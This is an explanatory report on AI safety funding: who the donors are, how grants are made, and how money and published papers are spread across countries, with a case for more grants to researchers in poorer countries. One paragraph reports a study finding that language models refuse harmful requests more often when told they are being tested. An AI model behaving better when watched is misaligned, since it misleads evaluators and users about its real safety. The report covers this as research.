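# Where AI safety research is funded, and the case for grants to researchers in poorer countries

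## AI safety research and the people who pay for it

AI safety research is work to understand and prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Researchers do it inside AI companies, at universities, in government institutes and at small charities, and some do it alone on a grant of a few thousand dollars. Most of the money comes from a few donors, companies and governments in rich countries, and most of it is spent near them. A much smaller amount reaches researchers in Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia. Whether donors should send more there depends partly on who pays now, what they pay for, and how the money reaches researchers.

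### Two senses of the term

People use "AI safety" in a narrow sense and a broad one, and a funding total means little unless the reader knows which sense it uses. The narrow sense covers catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as a system that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon. The broad sense covers all serious harms, including discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call the narrow sense the Catastrophic Conception and the broad one the Safety Conception. They argue for the broad one, partly because how a field is defined affects which projects get priority and which experts people listen to. They also observe that many researchers would agree with the broad definition if asked, but talk and act as if the narrow one were correct.

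A recent study from the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in Pilani, India, counts under both. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the same 199 harmful requests in English and in five Indian languages. In one version, a note before the request said that the conversation was a scored safety test. With that note, the models refused more often in every language, by 10.6 percentage points in English and by an average of 14.4 in the Indian languages. This matters to people worried about catastrophe because a model that behaves better when tested can pass a test it should fail. For a Tamil speaker, it means that test results make the product look safer than it is in daily use. The models were mid-sized and had their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the size of the gap may be different in the leading systems.

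Testing whether a face-recognition program makes more mistakes on darker-skinned women counts as AI safety research only in the broad sense, because those mistakes are harms from an AI system but nobody expects them to end civilisation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list algorithmic bias among the subjects that people in AI safety often treat as marginal.

The narrow sense is more prominent in public debate than in journals. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the kind of risk they address. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, an ordinary engineering problem. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI agent will accept correction. But the search ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums and much of the company research where people with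 the narrow concern tend to publish. Official usage tends towards the broad sense. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* covers effects on the labour market alongside cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

### From a few donors to a field of over a thousand people

Research in the narrow sense began with very little money, much of it from donors with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. That year it also started the Long-Term Future Fund, which became a regular source of grants for individuals. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari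 Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, began paying for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019. Large-scale government funding began in 2023, when Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute.

AI safety funding has since grown, and some of the funders have changed. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made $409 million in AI safety grants in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, and a Transformative AI Fund replaced it. New funders include the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, and a fund in Berlin with money from a German technology investor.

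*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the usual reference for the number of people working on AI safety. McAleese estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, with two half-time people counted as one. Of the 2025 total, 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, guessed how many staff at each worked on safety, and added up the guesses.

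The result is therefore closer to a count of people at AI safety organisations than of AI safety researchers, as a reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley pointed out and McAleese accepted. It omits academics who do safety work without the label, and people who work on safety only part of the time. The same reader said that many Chinese groups were missing, and that his own centre had about 18 technical staff where the list had 10. The list also overcounts some groups. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where one researcher thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant to the risks of advanced AI. Overall, the total is probably too low, and it is more than a year old. For anyone interested in poorer countries, the omissions matter more than the total, because a search for organisations will tend to miss student groups and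 lecturers working alone. Garg and colleagues' institute, for example, is not on the lists.

### Where the money comes from

AI companies pay for a good deal of safety research from their own budgets. McAleese counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. None of this money is given as grants, so outsiders can count the staff but can rarely see how much is spent, and a researcher in another country can get it only by taking a job. Companies also give some money away; for example, Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data made by human experts, opened a small safety fund in September 2026.

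Philanthropic foundations usually spend the wealth of one person or family. Coefficient Giving is the largest by far. Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on university research. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit whose interests include AI misuse and the welfare of AI systems.

Governments run their own institutes and also fund universities. McAleese counted 50 technical staff at the British institute. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, a programme for university research on interpreting and controlling AI.

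Pooled funds collect money from several donors and let someone else choose the grants, often a regrantor, who receives a budget and awards grants on their own judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has around 40 regrantors, whom it calls Speculators, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Manifund, an online platform where applicants post their proposals in public, also uses regrantors.

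These sources overlap. The British institute's Alignment Project draws on Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that then makes grants itself. Adding up the funders' totals therefore counts some money twice, though Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the broad picture.

### How a grant is made

Most of the money goes to grantees whom funders sought out. Coefficient Giving's staff usually find grantees through their own research. Macroscopic does the same and does not answer most proposals, while Astralis, a British and Swedish fund, takes no unsolicited requests. Other grants start with a request for proposals, in which a funder announces a topic, the conditions and usually a deadline. A few programmes accept applications on any AI safety subject all year round, and these matter most to newcomers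 unknown to funders.

At a foundation, the staff then choose who gets the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve part-time recommenders for its main round in 2026, and a regrantor can simply decide. Competition in open calls can be severe. When grantmaking.ai, a new project under Manifund, offered $1 million in the summer of 2026, it received 581 applications. The organisers screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects got money, about $30,000 each on average. Under 6 per cent of applications succeeded, for what most funders would consider a small grant, meaning up to about $50,000 for one person or a small team for a year or less.

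The wait varies a great deal, and it tends to grow with the sum. These are the terms that Manifund listed at the start of November 2026:

| Programme | Size of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot Impact, Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 as a rule | 12 days on average |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Berlin) | not published | first answer within 21 days |
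| Transformative AI Fund | usually $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, longer at present |
| Coefficient Giving, call for training programmes and groups | not stated for this call | within 3 months |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round 2026 | about $550,000 on average | over 5 months from deadline to results |

A funder's approval does not guarantee payment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund only recommends grants, which its donors then pay, and in October 2026 it withdrew one recommendation three days after publishing the list. The recipient must also be legally able to accept the money. Some funders pay individuals, but Mercor pays only institutions. A researcher without an institution may need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages the grant for a fee.

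### Which countries are "poorer"

The usual dividing line comes from the World Bank, which sorts countries every July by gross national income per person in the previous year. It converts the figures to dollars by a method that smooths out swings in exchange rates. For the year to June 2027, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), a country is high-income if that figure exceeds $14,375. Everything at or below the line is a low- or middle-income country, and the Bank divides these further:

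| Group | Income per person, 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Uganda, Rwanda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | China, Brazil, South Africa |

The examples come from the World Bank's lists for the previous year but are still correct. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), only six countries changed group in July 2026, and none of these eight was among them. Two of the six moved more because of revised statistics than because they had become richer. Togo rose a group mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7 per cent, and Jordan rose because its statisticians revised their estimate of the economy's size up by nearly 10 per cent.

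"The developing world" usually means much the same set of countries, and it is a poor unit for measuring research money, because China and India are both in it. China's income per person was $14,230, by the figures in Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High Income Group*. That is $145 under the line, in a country that leads the world in several technologies, AI among them. India's was $2,760, about a fifth as much. A statement that some percentage of safety researchers work in developing countries could therefore describe a few large groups in Beijing and nearly nobody anywhere else. It could also change overnight. If China crosses the line next July, the share of the world's safety researchers in low- and middle-income countries will drop without one person having moved. (China needs a little more than the missing 1 per cent, since the line itself rises with inflation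 and went up by about 3 per cent this year.)

India shows a different defect in the Bank's income groups. They are based on national averages, which conceal how income is spread inside a country, as Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* explains. Income per person is $5,579 in Karnataka, the state that contains the technology city of Bengaluru, and $984 in Bihar, according to the Free Press Journal's *Five Indian States Cross World Bank's Upper Middle Income Threshold*. As separate countries, Karnataka would be upper-middle-income and Bihar low-income. Grants to a machine-learning graduate in Bengaluru and to a college in Bihar would both count as grants to India, despite their very different circumstances. The practical remedy is to report China and India separately and to name the other countries where the figures are detailed enough. "Global South"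 and "Global Majority", which many organisations prefer, are political terms for roughly Africa, Latin America and most of Asia, and are not defined by an income threshold.

### Where a grant "is"

A claim that money "went to" a country can refer to where the donor is, where the organisation that received the grant is legally registered, or where the researcher works. If a donor in San Francisco pays a charity in London, which pays a researcher in Nairobi, the same grant could be counted as American, British or Kenyan. A table of grants by recipient organisation would list it under Britain and show no funding in Africa.

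Real funders are often hard to place in one country. Astralis pools money from donors in several countries, has legal homes in Britain and Sweden and a team that works remotely from three countries, and counts the Singapore AI Safety Hub among its grantees. Getting a grant can also depend on where applicants are, where their university is or where they will work. The Berlin fund has no geographic focus, so its grantees need not live in Germany, even though its donor and foundation are German. Mercor requires applicants to be in the United States or Britain, and AI Forge is open only to American universities. The Foresight Institute, in a call that closed in October 2026, strongly preferred people who would work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

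The researcher's workplace is usually the most informative of the three for judging whether a country is gaining expertise, but it does not show who directs the work. Public institutes from several countries, including Kenya, tested two language models for safety in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Singapore's institute led the exercise, ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote the guide for the human annotators (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The Kenyan staff judged the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes the arrangement as "extractive collaboration" because Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures, and the records do not show that it had a right to repeat the evaluation. That label is a little harsh,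 since the institutes discussed the categories of harm together and the Kenyan staff are co-authors. But a count by workplace would record their part as Kenyan safety research without showing that the main design decisions were made in Singapore.

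## How much of the money and research is in a few countries

In 2025 one American foundation supplied most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and American charities received most of what another large fund gave out. Papers are spread more widely across countries, with American organisations contributing to about a fifth of them and China and India both ranking in the top five. These figures measure different things, and each leaves out something that matters for poorer countries.

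### Donors

Manifund's bulletin of November 2026 has a table of thirteen funders, with what each gave for AI safety in 2025 and what it is likely to give in 2026. Three of them need a word of introduction. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors on where to give. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money for urgent projects, and Lightcone Commons is a shared grant round that opened in July 2026. Adding up the columns gives these shares, which do not sum exactly to 100 because of rounding:

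| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026, expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1,000M | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis | no figure | – | $100M | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $64M | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45M | 2% |
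| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | 3% | $40M | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 2% | $20M | 1% |
| Four smaller funders together | $7M | 1% | $33M | 2% |
| Total | $566M | | $1,852M | |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72 to 54 per cent even though its own giving more than doubles, because other funders are growing faster. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. One divided by the index is the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. That number is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, so the thirteen funders listed are about as concentrated as three of equal size.

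Even three may be too high a count, because Dustin Moskovitz gives through several funders. His fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's work, and he also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round of 2026, and roughly $5 million of the first Lightcone Commons round. A researcher whom Coefficient Giving has turned down can still apply to the other two, where different people judge the application, but much of the money comes from the same donor.

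The totals contain several errors, some of which make them too high and others too low. Some money is counted in two rows, such as the $1.75 million in 2025 grants that the Tactical Opportunities Fund made through Manifund, though this is only 0.3 per cent of the total. Coefficient Giving leaves some grants out of its public database. It says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, while the database lists $324 million for its entire main AI fund. Correcting either error would raise Coefficient Giving's share.

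Spending on other causes has the opposite effect. The $409 million includes $85 million from a second Coefficient Giving fund, which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Without that $85 million, the foundation's share of 2025 giving is 67 per cent. There is no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Including its 2025 grants would lower the share by at most a few more percentage points.

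The 2026 column is much less certain because it consists largely of plans. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. If a quarter of it went to other subjects, Coefficient Giving's share would be 47 per cent. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants. If none of that money arrived this year, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62 per cent. The figures therefore support only a rough estimate that its share is about half, perhaps more.

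The table also leaves out companies' own research budgets, government institutes and the science agencies that pay for most university research. Manifund's wider database, Trace, covers about $3.5 billion in grants from more than 800 funders but has a similar gap. Manifund compiles it mainly from funders' published lists and American tax filings, and the British AI Security Institute is the only government funder among its named sources. A grant from an Indian or Chinese ministry to a university laboratory would probably not appear in it. The 72 per cent is therefore Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropy, most of it for AI safety in the narrow sense. Its share of everything the world spends on safer AI must be lower, by an unknown amount.

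None of the thirteen funders is based in a low- or middle-income country. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Manifund, all American, account for 81 per cent of the 2025 total. The American share depends on whether funding is classified by the organisation's country or the donor's, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money that year came from Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian.

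Grants are less concentrated by number than by value. Coefficient Giving made 232 grants in 2025, averaging $1.8 million, while Manifund funded 144 projects at about $41,000 each. The difference became much wider in 2026, when BlueDot Impact made 1,181 Rapid Grants by November, averaging just under $3,000. That is more grants than Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund made in 2025 combined, for about 0.2 per cent of the money expected this year. A student in Lagos who wants $3,000 for computing time therefore has different likely funders from an institute that wants $3 million, and can learn very little from the funders' dollar totals.

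### Recipients

A rich American donor could in principle send all its money to Kenya, so the next thing to look at is who received it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is convenient for this because it publishes the amount of each grant and the charity that takes the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* has 88 grants worth $34.3 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's running list adds 115 from the main round of 2026, worth $63.1 million. Neither gives countries. The charities' names, legal forms and known addresses settle most cases, and sorting the grants that way produces this table:

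| Where the receiving charity is | Grants, 2025 | Dollars, 2025 | Grants, 2026 | Dollars, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 67 (76%) | $30.5M (89%) | 90 (78%) | $52.0M (82%) |
| Britain and the rest of Europe | 12 (14%) | $2.7M (8%) | 15 (13%) | $6.5M (10%) |
| Australia, Canada, Israel, Singapore | 2 (2%) | $0.2M (1%) | 3 (3%) | $2.2M (3%) |
| Unclear | 7 (8%) | $1.0M (3%) | 7 (6%) | $2.5M (4%) |
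| Any low- or middle-income country | 0 | $0 | 0 | $0 |

The table assigns each grant to the country of the organisation that received the money, so the zeros in the last row are misleading about where research is done. Roughly 35 of the 88 grants in 2025 went to a charity other than the project itself, usually a fiscal sponsor or a larger organisation acting as one. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a Californian charity, received three of these, all listed as American: one for work with a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, one of $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab in Britain, and one of $369,000 for the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi.

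ILINA is the only team in either year that clearly works mainly in a low- or middle-income country. Counting its grant as Kenyan gives Kenya 1.1 per cent of the 2025 money. The Oxford China Policy Lab, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI are British groups whose grants go to American charities on their behalf. Counting those grants as British raises Britain's share from about 2 per cent to 8 per cent. Reassigning all four groups' grants lowers the American share from 89 to 82 per cent. Recording grants under fiscal sponsors therefore understates how much money goes abroad, but in this list most of the difference goes to Britain, and American groups still receive most of the total.

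A group's recorded country can also change without anyone moving. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received its 2025 grant through the American arm of the charity Founders Pledge and its 2026 grant through the British arm. Alignment of Complex Systems, a research group in Prague, received its 2025 money through a Czech association called Epistea and its 2026 money through Epistea US, so a $1.6 million grant for Czech research counted as American in 2026. The same Czech association had received $505,000 in 2024 on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which is in Berkeley. A few changes of this kind could account for much of the difference between the two years in the table, so it would be a mistake to treat that difference as a trend.

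ILINA's recommendation rose from $369,000 in 2025 to $580,000 in 2026, but $459,000 of that is a matching pledge, which the donor pays only if the group raises money elsewhere. The unconditional part fell by two-thirds, to $121,000. About 79 per cent of ILINA's 2026 money is conditional, against 14 per cent for the round as a whole. This need not reflect a judgement about Kenya, since in 2025 applicants could choose to take money as a matching pledge and received a boost in the evaluation if they did. Still, a matching pledge is worth less to a group without other donors nearby.

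The Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied only 6 per cent of the 2025 money in Manifund's table, so its pattern may not hold for Coefficient Giving. Some of its grants also have nothing to do with AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI share of the 2025 round at about $29 million, with most of the rest going to biosecurity and smaller causes such as fertility and longevity. The list names only the first recipient of each grant, so it would not show if an American charity paid a researcher in Brazil from its general budget or brought a student from India to California for three months. The share that reaches people from poorer countries is therefore probably higher than 1 per cent, though nothing in the list suggests that it is large.

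### Published research

Papers show where people are doing the work, whoever pays for it. The Emerging Technology Observatory, or ETO, a data project at Georgetown University in Washington, has counted English-language papers on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 by the countries of their authors' institutions. It also counts top-cited papers, meaning the tenth of each year's papers with the most citations. Eight countries are in the top ten on both counts:

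| Country | Papers | Share of all papers | Top-cited papers | Share of top-cited papers | Part of the country's papers that are top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 1,643 | 30% | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 916 | 16% | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 264 | 5% | 10% |
| Britain | 2,471 | 4% | 313 | 6% | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 100 | 2% | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 209 | 4% | 14% |
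| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 230 | 4% | 19% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 100 | 2% | 10% |

France and Japan complete the top ten for all papers, and Singapore and South Korea complete it for top-cited ones. No country in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East is in either top ten. Japan is tenth for all papers with 931, so a country outside that top ten, such as Brazil or South Africa, could still have up to 930, which would be under 2 per cent of the world total.

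The last column, which divides one count by the other, shows a difference between China and India that the totals do not. A Chinese paper is about as likely as an American one to be among the most cited, while an Indian paper is less than a third as likely. Indian papers average 13 citations and American ones 48, partly because India's output has grown almost sixteenfold since 2019, compared with 66 per cent in the United States, and recent papers have had less time to collect citations. This does not explain the gap in top-cited papers, because each paper is compared only with others from the same year. Some of that gap may reflect quality, and some may arise because researchers tend to cite people they have met or worked with, but citation counts cannot show how much each contributes.

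China and India together account for about 16 per cent of the papers, though this figure counts some joint papers twice. They are the only low- or middle-income countries in either top ten. Tsinghua University in Beijing has the most top-cited papers of any institution, with 145, ahead of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh with 126.

The American shares of the money (over 80 per cent) and of the papers (21 per cent) cover different activities, so comparing them doesn't show that American research is unusually expensive. The grants come mostly from donors with the narrow concern about catastrophe. The papers cover far more, and universities and science agencies pay for many of them. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes its definition as "very broad". ETO trained a machine-learning model to pick out papers on safety, security and related concerns from a very large collection,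 and says the model sometimes picks the wrong ones.

ETO's ranking of companies shows the effect of that definition. Bosch, the German maker of car parts and household appliances, is eighth with 93 papers, and IBM, Tencent and Alibaba are also in the top ten. Anthropic and OpenAI are not, partly because AI companies publish much of their safety work on their own websites instead of in journals. But a list that ranks Bosch above Anthropic is clearly measuring something other than concern about uncontrollable AI.

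CSET, the Georgetown research centre that runs ETO, once used a narrower definition in a study of the field, counting only three kinds of technical work. Robustness research looks for conditions in which a system that usually works will fail, including deliberate attacks. Interpretability research tries to make a model's inner workings understandable, and reward learning is about teaching a system what people want when nobody can write it down as a formula. The study left out legal, political and social research. A list limited to catastrophic risks would include some policy work but leave out much of the robustness work, such as making a camera recognise road signs in the rain.

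Countries with many engineers and few groups devoted to catastrophic risk, probably including India and perhaps Germany, would drop down that list, while Britain would move up. It is harder to say how far China would fall, because McAleese's count of organisations, which is closer to the narrow sense, missed many Chinese groups, while ETO's count includes a lot of ordinary engineering. China's real share of narrow safety research lies somewhere between the shares in those two counts.

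The ETO figures also cannot show change over time. For 2018 to 2023, ETO put the American share at 30 per cent of about 45,000 papers, or some 13,500. For 2019 to 2024 it is 21 per cent, or 11,829. Moving the period forward by a year replaces a small early year with a larger recent one, so the number of American papers should have risen. Because it fell by over 1,600, ETO's data or method must have changed between the two counts, and the lower American share is not evidence that research has moved elsewhere.

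Language, missing information and international collaboration also distort the country shares. ETO covers only papers with English titles and abstracts, so it excludes work published only in Chinese and will also exclude some in Spanish, Portuguese and French. Some papers have no information about where their authors work. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each country, whoever led the work.

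### What one grant competition can show

Grant lists and paper counts include only successes. If hardly any money goes to Africa, they don't show whether funders are rejecting African applicants or few Africans are applying. The Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute, is one of the few programmes that have published information about applicants.

Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101 applications based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability. The shortlisted applicants worked with the institute on full proposals, which expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed, and 60 won funding. The winners were in eight countries, according to the UK government's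 *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. They included professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford and a nonprofit founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported four Canadian researchers among the winners, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, won funding for five full-time researchers.

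Applicants in 34 countries won nothing. Whether this suggests unfair reviewing depends on how many applications those countries sent. Sixty of the 800 applications won awards, so the success rate was 7.5 per cent. If reviewers were perfectly fair, all applications were equally good, and each of the 34 countries sent just one, each application would have had a 92.5 per cent chance of failing. The chance that all 34 failed would be 0.925 to the power of 34, or about 7 per cent. On average two or three would have won, but it would not be very surprising if none did.

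The answer changes quickly with a few more applications:

| Applications from each of the 34 countries | Total from the 34 | Awards expected | Chance of no award at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 2.6 | 7% |
| 2 | 68 | 5.1 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 102 | 7.7 | 0.04% |

With three applications each, luck can be ruled out for practical purposes. The 42 countries sent an average of about 19 applications each, but applications to a British fund for a specialised subject are unlikely to have been spread evenly. Most may have come from Britain, the United States and a few other countries, and many countries may have sent only one or two. The published numbers are consistent with this, but also with dozens of applications from poorer countries all failing.

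Even the second story would not prove bias. The 0.04 per cent is the chance of the result if all applications were equally strong, so a very low figure could mean that reviewers were unfair or that the applications differed in strength. A first-time applicant in a country with no alignment researchers has nobody to read a draft, and "team capability" was one of the criteria. Practical rules may also have put people off or ruled them out. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* states that grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that, except in unusual cases, winners receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones. A university would therefore need enough cash to cover salaries until the payments came.

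Testing for bias would require the number of applications and awards for each country. Grouping the countries by income would help, because single countries will have too few applications. If applicants from low- and middle-income countries won nothing, they would need to have submitted at least 39 applications for the probability of that happening by luck to be below 5 per cent, the usual threshold in statistics. The number of applications shortlisted from each country would help to show at which stage any bias arose. Only one application in eight got through the first stage, but three in five of those shortlisted won, so most rejections came before the institute had worked with anyone on a proposal.

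The reviewers' scores would be even more useful, along with each team's publications, the amount it requested and whether it was rejected on legal or financial grounds. An analyst could then compare applications of similar strength from different places. If applications with the same scores were funded at the same rate wherever they came from, that would suggest the final decisions were fair, but the scores themselves might be biased. Testing for that bias would require reviewers to rescore a sample of proposals with names and institutions removed.

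A second round would have added more data. The government said in February 2026 that one would open in the summer, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. So far, interest in the Alignment Project has come from 42 countries and its money has gone to eight. Either a fair competition with lopsided applications or an unfair one could produce those numbers, so anyone who wants to use them as evidence of discrimination would need the rest of the data from the institute.

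## Why funders, laboratories and researchers gather in the same cities

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from fortunes made in technology, and donors look for researchers mainly among people they know or can easily find out about. Many donors and leading laboratories are in the same few cities, so newcomers move there for training and jobs, and some later become grantmakers. This process favours California over Kenya even if donors have no preference between them, and some programmes also require people to attend in person.

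### Fortunes made in technology

Dustin Moskovitz made his money at Facebook, Jaan Tallinn at Skype and Eric Schmidt at Google. People who got rich from software are probably more willing than property developers to believe that it could become dangerous, and more likely to know someone working on the problem. Some have also invested in the industry they worry about. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. They moved their stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

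Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 is creating a new group of donors. The first figure below comes from KSL and the others from UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays estimates by the technology site TechCrunch:

| Who is giving | What they have promised | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the listing price |
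| Employees | Shares for charities of their choice | about $23 billion |
| Anthropic, matching employees' gifts | Three shares for one from longer-serving staff, one for one from newer staff | about $53 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares | about $80 billion at $95 a share |

In March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the co-founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge's value on paper has tripled in eight months.

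These promises are not specifically for AI safety. The fund's first commitment was $200 million for research on how AI affects workers, and charities working on poverty and animal welfare also hope for a share. If AI safety received even 1 per cent of the employees' gifts and the matching shares, it would get $760 million, more than the thirteen funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025. The new donors could also send a great deal to poor countries, as cash transfers or mosquito nets, without funding any research there.

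Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some gifts will go first into accounts from which the donor recommends grants later. Donors also sometimes fail to give what they promised. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but according to Manifund the money seems not to have arrived. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund promised grants to many charities linked to effective altruism, then collapsed with his cryptocurrency exchange in 2022.

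New donors with demanding jobs will probably ask people around them for advice. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has written that many of his colleagues are "socially integrated into the AI safety community", as Transformer reported. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. The director of Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that hopes for some of the money, told the Associated Press that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees, but thought that knowing the advisers who help donors plan their giving might matter more. A researcher in Nairobi is unlikely to know either the employees or the advisers.

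### How funders find researchers

Established funders also look for many of their grantees themselves. On 1 November, seven of the thirteen funders in Manifund's table had no general application, and those seven expected to give 92 per cent of the 2026 total. That figure overstates how closed the field is, because one of the seven, Coefficient Giving, accounts for over half the total and runs open calls on particular subjects and takes general applications for field-building. The other six, which expected to give 38 per cent of the total, had no open calls either.

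The OpenAI Foundation, the largest of the six, has published no way to apply for AI safety money, and all 15 jobs it was advertising were in San Francisco. One of them, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, pays $220,000 to $300,000 a year to run the foundation's model safety grants. It requires at least three years' experience in AI safety, and the foundation would prefer someone who already has relationships with safety organisations, government institutes and companies' safety teams. The officer will also decide which new organisations are needed and find people to start them. The foundation has opened other funding to competition, inviting proposals from cities around the world for a $50 million public services programme with the Rockefeller Foundation (2026).

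Grantmakers have sensible reasons to rely on people they know. It is hard to tell from a proposal whether its author will do good work, but a former supervisor can often tell them in five minutes. Open calls also give grantmakers a lot to read. In its new call for founders, Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions that appear AI-generated.

Personal judgement matters even where anyone can apply. Over 95 per cent of the applications that the Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluated in past rounds had already received a faster grant from one of its Speculators, so an applicant must usually convince one of these roughly 40 people before the main round begins.

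Some people who judge applications work with several funders. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates proposals for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences' head of AI safety left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. If an applicant makes a good or bad impression on one of these people, several funders may soon hear about it.

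Referrals can concentrate grants in a hub even without prejudice against outsiders. Suppose that 90 per cent of the people suggested by researchers in the hub also work there, as do 50 per cent of those suggested by researchers elsewhere. A funder starts with grantees split evenly between the hub and elsewhere, and each round of grantees suggests the next. The hub's share rises to 70 per cent, then 78, and eventually settles at 83. If the funder instead awards a quarter of its grants through an open call, and 30 per cent of those go to the hub, the hub's share settles at 64 per cent. These proportions are only illustrative, but they show how a fairly small open call can make a large difference.

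### Why newcomers move

A newcomer can learn the basics almost anywhere through BlueDot Impact's free online courses, which over 10,000 people have taken. But BlueDot has moved closer to the laboratories. It began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, moved to London in 2023 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, according to its *About us* page. It is building a campus there for more than 200 people.

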